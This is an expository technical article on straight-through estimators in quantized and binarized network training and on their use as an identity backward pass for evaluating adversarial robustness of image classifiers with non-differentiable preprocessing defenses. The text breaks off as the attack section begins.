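# Straight-through estimators and identity backward passes against non-differentiable defenses

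## Gradient-based attacks and defenses that remove the gradient

Small, deliberate changes to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make an image classifier return the wrong label. Some proposed defenses try to remove these changes by processing the picture before it reaches the classifier's neural network, for example by rounding the pixel values or compressing the picture as a JPEG. This processing also removes the derivative that standard attacks follow. To test such a defense, an evaluator can run the processing step as usual when computing the label, but treat it as if it left the picture unchanged when computing derivatives. This substitution is called the identity backward pass. It comes from the straight-through estimator, a rule for training networks that contain hard thresholds.

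### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed budget, so that a classifier gets it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines this formally. Given a distance measure D and a perturbation budget ε, x′ is an adversarial example for the natural input x if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier mislabels x′. For images, D is usually the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a common budget is 8/255 (about 0.031), or eight of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. The budget is a convention, and Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats poorly. They argue that it makes robustness a well-defined quantity, and that a model which fails under so narrow a budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic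 conditions too.

The setting throughout is white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the network, its weights and the defense. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the attacker lacks only the random numbers that a randomized defense draws at test time, but knows their distribution. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows its design, as long as the key is secret.

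Most evaluators look for adversarial examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). One step reads

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign( ∇L(f(x(t)), y) ) ]

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, which grows as the classifier gives y less probability. The gradient ∇L gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel brightens. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel, α is the step size, and Π clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point within these limits and repeats the step.

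Suppose ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, and the attack starts from the unaltered image. If a pixel at 140/255 has a gradient that stays negative, the attack darkens it to 138/255, 136/255, 134/255 and then 132/255, where clipping stops it from going lower. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a gradient of −0.3 has the same effect as one of −0.0003. If the gradient is exactly 0, its sign is also 0 and the pixel doesn't change.

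PGD is hard to beat on ordinary networks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that attacks relying on gradients alone were unlikely to do much better, though they could not exclude isolated inputs with higher loss. PGD remains a standard tool. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) runs it for 20 steps of size ε/4, with three random restarts, and keeps the worst result for each image.

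### The chain rule behind a rounding step

Now put a preprocessor g in front, so that the defended model is f(g(x)). Write z = g(x) for the processed image. If g treats each pixel separately, the chain rule gives the gradient for pixel i as a product:

∂L/∂xᵢ = g′(xᵢ) · ∂L/∂zᵢ

(If g mixes pixels, g′ becomes a matrix of derivatives, and the argument is the same.) The second factor is the gradient of the undefended network at the processed image. It is still usable, so whether the attacker gets a useful gradient depends on the first factor, g′.

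Let g round brightness to the nearest of eight levels. The quantization step Δ, the distance between neighboring levels, is then 1/7, about 0.143, and g(x) = Δ · round(x/Δ). Pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 both go to 0.571, so the slope between them is 0. The slope is 0 everywhere except at the points exactly halfway between two levels, such as 0.5, where the output jumps from 0.429 to 0.571 and no derivative exists. In mathematical terms, the derivative is zero almost everywhere. In *Torch.round() gradient*, a thread on the forum of the machine-learning library PyTorch, one reply differentiates the library's rounding function at the halfway point 1.5 and gets 0, although no derivative exists there.

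If the defense's derivative at a pixel is 0 and the network's own gradient there is −4, their product is 0 × (−4) = 0. The same happens at every pixel, so the PGD step becomes x(t+1) = x(t) and the attack stays at its starting point however many steps it runs. With a random start, the attack only adds one draw of random noise to the input.

Several defenses rely on steps of this kind to hinder attacks. Bit-depth reduction stores each pixel with fewer bits; *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) keeps three, which gives the eight levels above. JPEG compression splits the picture into small blocks and rounds off their fine detail. Thermometer encoding turns each brightness value into a row of ones followed by zeros, with more ones for higher values, so on ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Denoising replaces the picture with a cleaned-up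 estimate of it, for example by keeping a random subset of the pixels and rebuilding the simplest image that fits them. Guo and colleagues considered the missing derivative an advantage and wrote that g should ideally be "complex, non-differentiable, and potentially stochastic".

### Gradient masking and its varieties

The general term for this is gradient masking, which *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot and colleagues, 2016) used for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) later defined a defense as masking its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Under this definition, a defense can mask its gradients even if they are large and easy to compute, because they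 may still point the wrong way.

Training can cause gradient masking unintentionally. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes networks in which training on adversarial examples left the loss oddly curved near the data points, so a single step along the gradient produced a harmless image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguished such cases from defenses whose design spoils the gradient. They coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for the second group and found three kinds.

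A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because some operation has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. Rounding is a simple example. Defensive distillation is a less obvious one. This training method drives the network's output probabilities to extremes, so the computer can't calculate the gradient reliably even though every formula involved is differentiable. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated an attack on such a network and measured 95% accuracy under attack. When they took the gradient from the raw scores that precede the probabilities, accuracy fell to 1%.

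Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defenses that run the input through many rounds of computation before classifying it. The chain rule multiplies many factors across these rounds. Fifty factors of 0.5 shrink the gradient to less than 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size, and fifty factors of 1.5 make it more than 600 million times larger.

Stochastic gradients arise when the defense randomizes the input or the network, so that the gradient for one random draw says little about the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, invented for another purpose. They wanted physical objects that fool a classifier from any angle, and 3D-printed a turtle that it labeled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. If t is a random transformation, the method relies on the identity

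∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ]

and estimates the right-hand side by averaging the gradients of several draws at each step. Ten draws were enough for Athalye, Carlini and Wagner against a defense that switches off random neurons.

EOT does not fix the zero gradients caused by rounding, because it relies on the gradient of an average equaling the average of the gradients, which can fail completely when the function has jumps. When uniform random noise of width Δ is added to a pixel x before rounding, the average output equals x exactly, away from the ends of the brightness range, and so has slope 1. Yet each draw has slope 0, so the average of the slopes is also 0. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models on small devices, lists EOT among the ways around the zero derivatives of quantized networks, whose internal numbers are rounded. The survey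 is right that those zeros give a false sense of security, but averaging backpropagated gradients helps only if something else has first made them nonzero.

### Why a stalled attack proves little

A model is robust on an image if no input within the perturbation budget fools it. An attack searches those inputs for one that the model misclassifies, and it can fail either because none exists or because the search was poor. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on the model's true robustness, and a better attack can lower it. When the gradient is zero, a gradient-based attack hardly searches at all. Carlini and colleagues point out that gradient masking can make attacks fail without shrinking the space of adversarial perturbations.

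The pixel at 0.52 shows how this can happen. With a budget of 0.031 the attacker may darken it to 0.49, which lies on the other side of the halfway point and rounds to 0.429. The network then receives a change of 0.143, more than four times the budget. Nothing in the derivative at 0.52 gives any hint of it. Whether enough such jumps exist to change the label depends on f and g and on the image, and a zero gradient is no evidence either way. (In principle a rounding step could remove every adversarial example from some image. One would have to find out by attacking it competently.)

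Papernot and colleagues showed that attackers do not need the defended model's gradient. They trained a substitute network to imitate the target's labels, computed adversarial examples on the substitute, and fed them to the target. Against a classifier trained on adversarial examples of size 0.15, a direct one-step attack of size 0.3 succeeded 10.12% of the time, while examples from the substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. The classifier was therefore still vulnerable to inputs that the direct attack had missed.

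Their other results suggest that failed attacks don't always mean masking. When they trained the classifier on examples of size 0.3 instead, the two success rates at size 0.3 were 0.91% and 1.31%, and at size 0.4 the direct attack succeeded more often, 29.56% against 10.30%. That looks like real resistance, at least to these attacks.

Pintor and colleagues report results for a JPEG preprocessing defense, which has no derivative. It kept 85% accuracy when the attack had no gradient to use, and 1% when they supplied an approximate gradient, a method called BPDA. They changed the attack algorithm at the same time, and the model contained a second layer that hampers gradients, so the drop does not isolate the effect of JPEG.

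### Warning signs

Since masking is so easy to mistake for robustness, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed five kinds of behavior that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. Many small steps should find at least what one big step finds, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks, which do without the model's internals, do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and more.
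- Attacks with an unlimited budget do not reach 100% success. Carlini and colleagues add a concrete limit: at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture into uniform gray, so no classifier can beat guessing.
- Random sampling, say of 100,000 points within the budget, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not bring more success.

Against a network with thermometer encoding, the designers' own white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while a black-box attack using adversarial examples computed on a different network lowered it to 67%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took the black-box attack's greater success as evidence of shattered gradients.

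Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern six years later in a defense that gives the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of its inner layers by an unusual voting rule. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was 61.8% under AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, and 54.0% under a direct PGD attack with 500 steps. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the voting rule with a plain average, attacked that easier model, and used the resulting images against the real one. Accuracy fell to 32.6%, and to about 11% with EOT and further tuning. These figures come from 100 test images, so each is uncertain by a few points, but the drop is much larger than that.

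Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack itself. They retrained the last layer of the network so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checked whether the attack found it. The defense's original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time. They also had to correct their own results, because a bug in the first version of their report had let the perturbations grow far beyond the budget.

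Pintor and colleagues automated the check for shattered gradients. Their program computes the gradient on a few inputs and reports a problem if the gradient is zero or the computation returns an error. AutoAttack now also warns about zero gradients. These checks catch pure rounding immediately but miss gradients that are nonzero and misleading.

Recent papers still check for the signs of obfuscated gradients listed in 2018. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks a new network module for them. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, treats transferred attacks outperforming white-box ones as the primary sign, and reports that white-box attacks did better. Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned that their signs may not cover every case of gradient masking. Randomized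 defenses often defeat gradient-free attacks as well, so a black-box attack can do worse than a white-box attack even when the white-box gradient is poor.

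## The straight-through estimator in binary and quantized networks

Zero derivatives were a problem in training neural networks long before anyone used them as a defense. A neuron with a hard threshold, which outputs 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise, blocks the gradient just as a rounding step does, but here the gradient is needed to update weights instead of pixels. The straight-through estimator (STE) keeps the threshold in the forward pass and uses the derivative of another function, called the surrogate, in the backward pass. The simplest surrogate is the identity.

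### The perceptron rule

The oldest version predates backpropagation. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from 1957, is a single artificial neuron that outputs sign(w·x), either +1 or −1, for an input vector x and a weight vector w. Long, Yin and Xin (2020), in *Learning Quantized Neural Nets by Coarse Gradient Method for Non-Linear Classification*, compare its training rule with the chain rule. For the squared error between the output and the correct label y, the chain rule gives (up to a constant factor)

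(sign(w·x) − y) · sign′(w·x) · x

This is 0 wherever it exists, because sign′ is. Rosenblatt's update, with step size η, was

w ← w − η · (sign(w·x) − y) · x

The only difference is the factor sign′, which the perceptron rule in effect sets to 1.

With x = (1, 2), y = +1 and w = (0.5, −0.5), the dot product w·x is −0.5, so the output is −1 and the error term is −2. With η = 0.1, the update adds 0.2 · (1, 2) to the weights, giving (0.7, −0.1). Now w·x = 0.5 and the output is correct, although the true gradient was zero throughout.

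For a single neuron, the rule is guaranteed to find a weight vector that classifies all the training examples correctly, if one exists. The guarantee does not extend to networks with several layers. For those, researchers replaced hard thresholds with smooth sigmoid curves, through which ordinary backpropagation works.

*AdaSTE* (Le, Høier and colleagues, 2021) traces attempts to train binary networks from the early 1990s. Some researchers perturbed individual neurons and observed the effect, which scales badly, while others replaced the derivative of the sign function with that of a smooth function. The modern straight-through estimator dates from a 2012 video lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, who proposed backpropagating through the hard thresholds of a multi-layer network as if each were the identity. According to *AdaSTE*, Hinton credited the idea to Alex Krizhevsky.

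### Random gates and the name "straight-through"

Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, gave the estimator its name. They wanted to save computation by switching off large parts of a network for any given input. The gates that do this have to output exactly 0 most of the time, so a smooth curve would not work. The gates were also random, with gate i outputting hᵢ = 1 with probability pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−aᵢ)), where aᵢ is the weighted sum of the gate's inputs, and hᵢ = 0 otherwise.

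The randomness helps, because the average loss is a smooth function of aᵢ even though every single output is hard. For one gate, with L(1) and L(0) the loss when the gate is open and shut,

E[L] = p · L(1) + (1 − p) · L(0)

dE[L]/da = p(1 − p) · (L(1) − L(0))

A useful gradient therefore exists, but computing it directly would mean rerunning the network with each gate open and shut, which is impractical with thousands of gates. Bengio and colleagues proved that (h − p) · L, which needs only one run, equals this gradient on average. This estimator is a special case of REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. It is unbiased but noisy, because the only feedback for each gate is the final loss, which all the other gates also affect.

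The straight-through estimator is simpler:

gᵢ = ∂L/∂hᵢ

Here gᵢ is the estimated gradient for aᵢ and is unrelated to the preprocessor g. Ordinary backpropagation computes the right-hand side, and the rule passes it back through the threshold unchanged.

Bengio and colleagues called this estimator clearly biased, but said it has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, though not necessarily when the gradient passes back through more hidden layers. They gave no proof, and the sign can be wrong even for one gate. Suppose the loss is L(h) = (h − 0.3)², where h is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. Opening the gate raises the loss from 0.09 to 0.49, so the true gradient is positive. The derivative 2(h − 0.3) is 1.4 at h = 1 and −0.6 at h = 0. If the gate opens with probability 0.2, the estimator averages 0.2 × 1.4 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.2, which has the wrong sign. This cannot happen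 if the loss only rises, or only falls, as h goes from 0 to 1. With more layers, ∂L/∂h is itself built from such estimates, and their errors multiply.

Their experiment used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. A layer of 2,000 hidden units fed the classifier, and each unit had its own gate. A penalty during training kept about 10% of the gates open on average. The straight-through network misclassified 1.39% of the test images, the lowest rate of the seven methods. The best baseline, whose gates were ordinary rectifiers (units that output max(0, a)), misclassified 1.60%. The unbiased estimator misclassified 1.89% and needed a learning rate for its gates 100 times smaller than the rest of the network's. The gap between 1.39% and 1.60% is only 21 images out of 10,000, and the comparison gives one figure per method, so it is weak evidence for the ranking. It is stronger evidence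 that such a crude rule can train the gates at all, and Bengio and colleagues were surprised by how well it did.

They also tried multiplying the copied gradient by the derivative of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), as the formula for dE[L]/da suggests, but this did worse. Later papers, including Long and colleagues' paper, still credit them with the sigmoid version.

### Binarized networks and latent weights

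Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, made every weight and every hidden activation (the output of a neuron inside the network) either +1 or −1. Such a network takes little memory and can replace most of its arithmetic with operations on single bits. Write r for the value before the threshold and q = sign(r) for the value after it. Their backward rule was

∂L/∂r ≈ ∂L/∂q if |r| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

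This is the saturated straight-through estimator. Its surrogate is the "hard tanh", which equals r between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. Courbariaux and colleagues report that performance got significantly worse when they also let the gradient through for large r.

Binary weights raise a further difficulty, because gradient descent takes small steps and a weight of +1 or −1 has no room for them. Suppose an optimizer takes a step of 0.01 and then rounds. It computes sign(1 − 0.01) = +1, and it will compute the same thing forever. The solution is to keep a second, real-valued copy of each weight, the latent weight. The network runs on the sign of the latent weight, while the gradient steps add up in the latent weight itself. If that starts at 0.035 and each step lowers it by 0.01, it passes through 0.025, 0.015 and 0.005, and on the fourth step it reaches −0.005 and the binary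 weight flips. (An image under attack behaves similarly: the attack adds up small changes in x while the classifier receives only g(x).)

Courbariaux and colleagues also clipped the latent weights to the range from −1 to 1. Without clipping, the latent weights can grow very large with no effect on the binary weights. A latent weight of 3 would need 300 steps of 0.01 to get back to zero, even though it gives the same binary weight as a latent weight of 0.005.

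The binarized networks had error rates close to those of full-precision networks. On CIFAR-10, two implementations had test error rates of 10.15% and 11.40%, while the full-precision results listed for comparison ranged from 7.62% to 11.68%. On MNIST, the better implementation had an error rate of 0.96%, compared with 0.94% for full precision.

Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues (2016), in *Quantized Neural Networks*, offered a derivation of the saturated rule. It starts from a random version of the threshold:

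q = +1 with probability (r + 1)/2, and −1 otherwise

with the probability clipped to lie between 0 and 1. For r between −1 and 1 the average output is

E[q] = (r + 1)/2 − (1 − r)/2 = r

and for larger or smaller r it stays at +1 or −1. The average output is therefore exactly the hard tanh of r. For r = 0.4, the output is +1 seven times in ten and averages 0.4.

The next layer multiplies these outputs by its weights and adds them up, so its input is

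W·q = W·HT(r) + noise

where HT is the hard tanh and the noise averages zero. In a wide layer the noise is a sum of many independent terms that partly cancel, so Hubara and colleagues expected the first part to dominate and dropped the noise when taking the derivative. What remains is the derivative of the hard tanh, 1 inside the range and 0 outside, which is the saturated estimator.

The neurons' average outputs dominate the noise only if their contributions to the next layer line up. Suppose 1,000 neurons with r = 0.4 all feed the next layer through weights of +1. The averages add up to 400, and the noise has a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.84), or about 29. With ten neurons the figures are 4 and 2.9, so width helps. But if the 1,000 weights are +1 and −1 at random, the averages largely cancel, and their sum is typically around 13 while the noise is still 29. The derivation also differs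 from practice, because Hubara and colleagues mostly used the plain sign function, which turns r = 0.4 into +1 every time. The gap of 0.6 between that output and the hard tanh is a fixed error that does not average out. The derivation makes the rule plausible and explains where the cutoff comes from, but it does not prove that the rule works for deterministic networks.

The same rule extends to values with more than two levels. Hubara and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet, an image classifier, with 1-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and it correctly classified 51% of the images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They also trained small recurrent language models with 4-bit weights and activations that were about as accurate as their 32-bit counterparts. Training that simulates low precision so that the finished network tolerates it is now called quantization-aware training,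 and straight-through estimators are still its usual tool. The 2016 rule has barely changed. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks with binary activations to study what hidden layers retain about their inputs. Their backward pass uses the saturated estimator, including its cutoff.

### Two estimators with one name

*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (Walker, Khajehnejad and Razi, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "straight-through" in the literature. The first is plain substitution, in which a deterministic threshold is given a derivative of 1. The second is an estimator derived for random (Bernoulli) neurons, where the problem is better defined because there is a true gradient to estimate.

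The derivation goes as follows. Let a neuron output o = 1 with probability F(h), where h is its input and F is a smooth increasing function such as the sigmoid. As with the gates above, the gradient of the average loss contains the product

F′(h) · (L(1) − L(0))

The difference L(1) − L(0) is expensive to compute. It also equals the integral of dL/do as o runs from 0 to 1, so one can approximate it by the derivative at a single point, namely the output that the neuron happened to produce. This gives

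F′(h) · dL/do

If the loss is linear in o, its derivative is the same everywhere, so the estimator is exact. If the loss is curved, the estimator has an error. In the gate example with L(h) = (h − 0.3)², the true difference is 0.4, but the derivative is either 1.4 or −0.6, depending on the draw. The average derivative is exactly 0.4 when p = 0.5, but −0.2 when p = 0.2.

The plain substitution omits the factor F′(h), which Bengio and colleagues tried and discarded. The saturated estimator includes it implicitly. In the derivation from random binarization, F rises from 0 to 1 as r goes from −1 to 1, so F′ is 1/2 inside that range and 0 outside. The outputs +1 and −1 are two units apart, which doubles the estimate of the loss difference, so the product inside the range is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

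Walker and colleagues also asked when the estimator is unbiased in a deep network. Their strict conditions include that each neuron's probability of firing is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs and that the loss is linear in the final outputs. Real networks violate both of these conditions, and the bias compounds from layer to layer. Walker and colleagues report that methods of this family still often train better than unbiased sampling does. They guess that a deterministic forward pass removes enough noise to make the bias worth accepting, but say that this still needs a formal treatment.

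The same estimator exists for choices among more than two options, where a softmax function turns a vector θ into probabilities π and the network draws one option at random. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) calls the straight-through rule biased because it replaces the derivative of the drawing step with the identity matrix. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) describes it as an unbiased estimate of a first-order approximation to the gradient. Both descriptions are correct. If f(eᵢ) is the loss when the network picks option i, the true gradient is a weighted sum of differences f(eᵢ) − f(eⱼ). Replacing each difference with its linear approximation ∇f(eⱼ)·(eᵢ − eⱼ) gives exactly the average of the straight-through estimate, so the bias comes entirely from the curvature of f.

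Rounding and JPEG compression are deterministic, so the theory of Bernoulli neurons doesn't directly apply when an attacker backpropagates through them as if they were the identity.

### Coarse gradients and the choice of surrogate

When the backward pass doesn't match the forward pass, backpropagation still returns a vector, which Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) named the coarse gradient in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*. They stressed that it is not the gradient of the loss, and in general not the gradient of any function.

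For example, let the loss be q₁·q₂, where q₁ = sign(r₁) and q₂ = sign(r₂), and use the identity as surrogate. The coarse gradient at (r₁, r₂) is then (sign(r₂), sign(r₁)). Along the four sides of the rectangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1), (2, 1) and (−1, 1), taken in that order, the coarse gradient predicts changes of −3, +2, −3 and +2, a total of −2. A true gradient would give a total of 0 around any closed path, because the function has the same value at the start and the end. The coarse gradient is therefore not the gradient of any function, and the usual argument that gradient descent lowers the loss does not apply.

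Yin and colleagues found a setting in which they could supply another argument. Their network has two layers and computes

y = v₁·σ(z₁·w) + … + vₘ·σ(zₘ·w)

where σ outputs 1 for positive values and 0 otherwise. The vectors z₁ to zₘ are patches of the input, with independent Gaussian entries. All patches share the weight vector w, and v holds the weights of the second layer. A network of the same form, with weights v* and w*, produces the labels, so a perfect solution exists.

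The loss is piecewise constant in w for any one input, but not when averaged over all Gaussian inputs. With a single patch and v = v*, the two networks disagree exactly when w and w* put z on different sides of the threshold, which happens with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between w and w*. The average loss is therefore v²θ/(2π), which falls smoothly as w turns towards w*. Backpropagation misses this slope for the same reason that expectation over transformation fails on rounding. Yin and colleagues could calculate the average coarse gradient and compare it with the true gradient of the average loss.

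They did so for three surrogates: the identity, the ReLU max(0, x), and the clipped ReLU, which also goes flat above 1. In each case the average coarse gradient for w never points against the true one, in the sense that their inner product is never negative. For the identity the inner product is

sin θ · (v·v*)² / ((2π)^(3/2) · ‖w‖)

and for the ReLU it is half that. By this measure alone the identity looks like the better choice.

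The identity nonetheless fails in some places where the ReLU works. They prove that with the ReLU or the clipped ReLU, the average loss falls at every step and the weights converge to a saddle point or a minimum (possibly only a local one), provided the learning rate is small enough and w stays away from zero. This result does not hold for the identity near certain local minima where w points exactly opposite to w*. Following the true gradient there cannot lower the loss, and the ReLU's coarse gradient shrinks to zero. The identity's coarse gradient does not shrink to zero, so the weights keep moving and the loss starts to rise. For two patches and v* = (1, 0), the length of the identity's coarse gradient at such a minimum is about 0.089.

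One might object that these are bad minima, and that being pushed out of them is no great loss. At the correct solution, v = v* and w = w*, the identity's coarse gradient does vanish, so within this model the theorem leaves the best solution alone. The case against the identity in real networks rests more on the experiments. Yin and colleagues trained three image classifiers with quantized activations and ordinary weights, and measured these validation accuracies:

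| Network and activation precision | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 on MNIST, 2 bits | 98.49% | 99.24% | 99.23% |
| LeNet-5 on MNIST, 4 bits | 98.98% | 99.32% | 99.24% |
| VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, 2 bits | 86.58% | 88.69% | 90.92% |
| VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 90.19% | 92.01% | 92.08% |
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 2 bits | 46.52% | 48.05% | 88.39% |
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 54.16% | 86.59% | 91.24% |

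The choice of straight-through estimator hardly matters on the shallow LeNet-5, but it determines whether training works on the 20-layer ResNet. With 2-bit activations on the ResNet, the ReLU does almost as badly as the identity, even though the ReLU has a guarantee in the two-layer model.

Yin and colleagues tested whether the identity only failed to find good weights or also drove the network away from them. They started from the good ResNet-20 solutions with 4-bit activations and continued training with the identity at a tiny learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Loss and error rose significantly within 20 epochs (passes through the training data). After 200 more epochs at normal learning rates, the network had settled at a much worse solution. Because the loss landscape doesn't depend on the surrogate, the choice of surrogate must have caused the decline.

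A quantized ReLU is flat below zero and above its highest level. The identity surrogate passes gradient in both regions, although a small change to the input there has no effect, and the plain ReLU does so in the upper region. Of the three surrogates, only the clipped ReLU is flat in both. This agrees with what Courbariaux and colleagues saw when they removed the cutoff. Long and colleagues later proved convergence for a family of surrogates that are zero for negative inputs and have a slope between two positive limits for positive inputs. Their result covers classification with two-layer networks whose second layer is fixed, and it assumes that the classes lie in mutually orthogonal subspaces.

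### Why the surrogate matters less for weights

These findings concern activations. For weights, the shape of the surrogate seems to make almost no difference. Researchers have proposed many surrogates that follow the steps of a rounding function more closely than a straight line does. Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024) describe 15 of them in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* and prove that a large class of these surrogates trains a network in nearly the same way as the plain estimator with derivative 1.

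The reason lies in the latent weights. The network notices a latent weight only when it crosses from one rounding cell into the next. Inside a cell, the surrogate merely sets how fast the latent weight travels. Suppose a surrogate has slope 0.5 in one half of a cell of width Δ and 1.5 in the other half. Crossing the cell then takes as long as crossing a cell of width

(Δ/2)/0.5 + (Δ/2)/1.5 = 4Δ/3

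at slope 1. The plain estimator with its learning rate multiplied by 3/4 crosses in the same time. (The proof requires a slope that changes gradually, so this two-speed profile is only an illustration.) One also has to shift the starting weights, so that each has the same share of its journey left.

With these two adjustments, the latent weights of the two networks drift apart at each step by an amount proportional to the square of the learning rate, plus a term that is zero as long as both networks round to the same weights. The Adam optimizer needs no adjustment, because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels the slope. Schoenbauer and colleagues report that the equivalence held in experiments with a small MNIST network and with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The theorems assume that the slope never falls below some positive minimum. Many surrogates in use violate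 this assumption, but Schoenbauer and colleagues argue that the conclusion still holds. They do not cover activations, and their argument has no obvious counterpart there, because the network computes each activation afresh for every input and keeps no latent copy that accumulates steps.

Another line of work asks why the derivative of 1 is reasonable for weights in the first place. Le and colleagues point to mirror descent, an established optimization method. Suppose the weights w must be positive and add up to 1. One form of mirror descent multiplies each weight by e^(−η·∂L/∂w) and then rescales them all. Write w as the softmax of a vector θ and take logarithms, and the update becomes

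θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂w

Ordinary gradient descent on θ would include the derivative of the softmax. Mirror descent omits it, just as the straight-through estimator omits the derivative of the sign function, and mirror descent has a convergence theory. The parallel is only partial, because the softmax is smooth and the sign function isn't. Methods that build on this parallel start with a soft function and harden it slowly during training. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) cites a counterexample by Bai, Wang and Liberty, a convex problem on which BinaryConnect, a forerunner of binarized networks that already used latent weights, never converges.

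### Finite training data

Yin and colleagues assumed they had the exact average over all possible inputs, which amounts to unlimited data. With a finite training set, the loss is piecewise constant again, and there is no smooth average to compare with. In *Beyond Discreteness*, Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025) gave the first analysis of how much data the method needs. Their network resembles the one above, but its first-layer weights are also binary and its second layer is fixed. In the backward pass, they use the identity for the weights and the ReLU for the activations.

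The proof relies on the coarse gradient being close to a multiple of w − w*, the difference between the current weights and the correct ones, when there are enough examples. A step against the gradient then moves every wrong weight in the right direction. With n weights, each of size 1/√n, the gradient component that corrects a wrong weight is of order 1/√n, while the random error from using N examples is of order √(n/N). The error is therefore relatively small when N is large compared with n². Jeong and colleagues prove that on the order of n² examples are enough for the average of the weights over the course of training to round to the correct answer, and their experiments suggest that fewer are not enough. The proof needs on the order of n⁴ examples for the current weights, rather than their average, to keep hitting the correct answer exactly. For n = 100, this means 10,000 examples for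 the average and 100 million for the current weights, ignoring constant factors.

Training can reach the correct weights and then leave them. If the labels contain noise, the coarse gradient at the correct weights is not zero, so the latent weights drift until one of them changes sign. The gradient then pulls it back, and the cycle repeats. Jeong and colleagues consider this movement useful because the same mechanism keeps the weights from getting stuck at wrong values, as they would without latent copies. They also found that the method fails on general non-Gaussian data, but works again when the data is normalized. So the Gaussian assumption, which almost all of this theory shares, matters for more than the proofs.

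Ying does without it, at the price of a simpler network. The output weights are fixed at plus or minus the same value, the first layer starts at zero, and the loss is the hinge loss, which is zero once an answer is right by a sufficient margin. With the identity as surrogate, every neuron's weight vector then remains a multiple of one shared vector u, and if the network is wide enough, training reduces to

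u ← u + η · y · x whenever the sign of u·x is wrong or zero

This is again the perceptron rule, which is exact subgradient descent (gradient descent for functions with kinks) on the convex loss max(0, −y·u·x). Along this path, the coarse gradient matches the gradient of that convex loss, although it is not the gradient of the network's own loss. The reduction was already known, and Ying uses it to bound the error on new data. If the two classes are separable with margin γ and the inputs have length at most R, one pass over n examples gives an expected error rate of at most R²/(γ²n) for a randomly chosen iterate. With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 1%.

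This result differs from that of Yin and colleagues, who found the identity to be a bad choice, but they trained both layers, used a squared loss, and started from arbitrary points. In Ying's setting, the network can only separate the classes with one straight boundary, and Rosenblatt's rule already worked for that task.

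## The identity backward pass as an attack on a defended classifier

A straight-through estimator supplies a usable derivative for weights behind a hard threshold. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues applied the same rule to pixels behind a preprocessor in order to attack defended classifiers of the form f(g(x)). In these classifiers, the preprocessor g returns something close to its input, such as a denoised copy of the picture, but has no useful derivative.

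### Definition and algorithm

If g(x) is close to x, one can guess that the derivative of g is close to the derivative of x, which is 1. Setting g′ to 1 in the chain rule leaves only the classifier's own gradient. At an input x̂, the approximation reads

∇f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇f(x) at x = g(x̂)

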